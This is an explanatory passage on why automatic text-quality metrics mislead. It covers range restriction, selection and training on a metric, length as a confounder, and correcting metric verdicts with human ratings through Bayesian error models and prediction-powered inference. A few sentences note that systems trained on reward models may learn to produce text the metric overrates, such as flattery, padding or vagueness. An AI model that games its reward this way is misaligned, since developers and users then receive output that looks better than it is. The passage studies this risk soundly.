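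A narrower range of quality weakens prediction and lowers the odds ratio per standard deviation, even when the curve stays the same. If a study of only the best systems cuts the standard deviation of the invented metric's scores from 0.15 to 0.05, the AUC falls from about 0.72 to 0.58. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) raised this concern about the translation competitions, where correlations as high as 0.9 came from large sets of systems, and questioned whether such metrics could help to tune systems that are already good. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) later found that metrics miss small differences in quality most often when the translations are good and similar to one another, as is increasingly common.

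Developers can also break the relation by optimising for the metric. Suppose that each text's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. Among ordinary systems, the errors average out over many texts, so a system whose average score is one point higher has average quality one point higher. If a developer has a system write ten drafts of each text and keeps the one with the highest score, the average score rises by about 2.2 points but quality rises by only 1.1, because selection favours drafts with high errors as well as high quality. A curve fitted to the ordinary systems would predict twice the real improvement. Training a system on the metric can do more damage, since the system may learn to produce text that the metric overrates. Freitag and colleagues note that developers increasingly use metrics both to select translations and to train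 systems, and that this can bias the metrics.

A metric such as text length can predict acceptance accurately even though raising it doesn't improve acceptance. Suppose that readers care about facts, that each fact adds 0.5 to the log odds of acceptance, and that every summary spends ten words on each fact. A regression on length alone then gives an odds ratio of 1.65 for ten extra words, and its predictions for summaries of this kind are correct. If a developer interprets the odds ratio as causal and makes the system add ten words of padding, the acceptance rate won't rise, because the number of facts stays the same, and it may fall if readers dislike padding. Padding a randomly chosen half of the summaries and comparing acceptance rates would expose the mistake. Adding the number of facts to the regression would not, because facts and length are perfectly correlated in these data.

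This risk matters in practice because developers train language models with reward models, which are metrics fitted to human preferences. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* cites 2026 work that found reward models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The judges in the Bridge study seemed to give length too little weight, so developers can't assume which way a metric will err.

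### Correcting a metric with a few human labels

If the relation between metric scores and human ratings may change with every new system, it is safest to estimate it from human ratings of the systems being compared. Evaluators can then use a small sample of these ratings to correct a large number of metric scores.

Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, first measured how often uncorrected metrics agree with human evaluation. For each pair of chatbots, summarisers or translation systems, they counted how often the metric scored each system's output higher, tested the difference for significance and compared the result with a human evaluation. The two agreed for only about half of the pairs. In about 30% of cases the metric showed a significant difference where people found none, and in 10% to 20%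 it significantly favoured the system that people liked less. It almost never missed a difference that people had found.

A simplified version of their correction, without ties, shows how a metric can prefer the wrong system. Suppose that when people prefer system A's text, the metric agrees 70% of the time, and when people prefer B's text, the metric still chooses A 40% of the time. If people prefer A in a share p of the comparisons, the metric prefers A in a share

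0.7p + 0.4(1 − p)

Suppose the metric scores A higher than B in 54% of 1,000 comparisons. By an ordinary test, A is significantly better (p-value 0.01). Solving the equation gives p = 47%, so people slightly prefer B.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the 70% and the 40% from human ratings, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected 47%. With 100 human verdicts, its standard error is about 17 percentage points, compared with 5 when p is estimated from the human verdicts alone. Deriu and colleagues therefore use the human verdicts twice, to estimate the metric's error rates and to estimate p directly. In their Bayesian model, the shares of wins, ties and losses and all the error rates are uncertain quantities. They declare a system better only when the probability that its share of wins exceeds its share of losses is above 97.5%.

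They collect the human ratings in batches. After each batch, they use the model to decide whether the comparison between a pair of systems is settled or needs more ratings, until the budget runs out. This procedure needed about half the usual number of human ratings and reached the same outcome as the full human evaluation in 95% of cases. Some of the saving comes from stopping early on clear-cut pairs, which would reduce the number of ratings even without a metric. Checking after every batch also makes it more likely that a system wins by chance. The model assumes that the metric's error rates depend only on which text people prefer. If the metric makes more errors on difficult texts, the correction will be off whenever the rated sample contains too many or too few of them.

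A simpler method from survey statistics avoids modelling the errors. Suppose that people prefer A in 45% of 200 randomly chosen comparisons. The metric prefers A in 52% of the same 200 and in 54% of all 10,000 comparisons. The sample was therefore slightly unfavourable to A by the metric's measure, and the analyst adjusts the human figure upwards:

45% + λ × (54% − 52%)

The best weight λ is the slope from a linear regression of the human verdicts on the metric's verdicts. With the error rates above, λ is 0.3, so the estimate becomes 45.6%. Machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference.

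With this method, a metric saves much human work only if its verdicts correlate strongly with the human ones. If the correlation is ρ, the metric reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², provided that there are many more metric scores than human ratings. The metric in the example has a ρ of 0.3, so it replaces only 9% of the human ratings. A metric with a ρ of 0.71 would replace half of them. The rated comparisons must be a random sample of those the metric scores, because an analyst who reuses old ratings of other systems is again assuming that the relation carries over.
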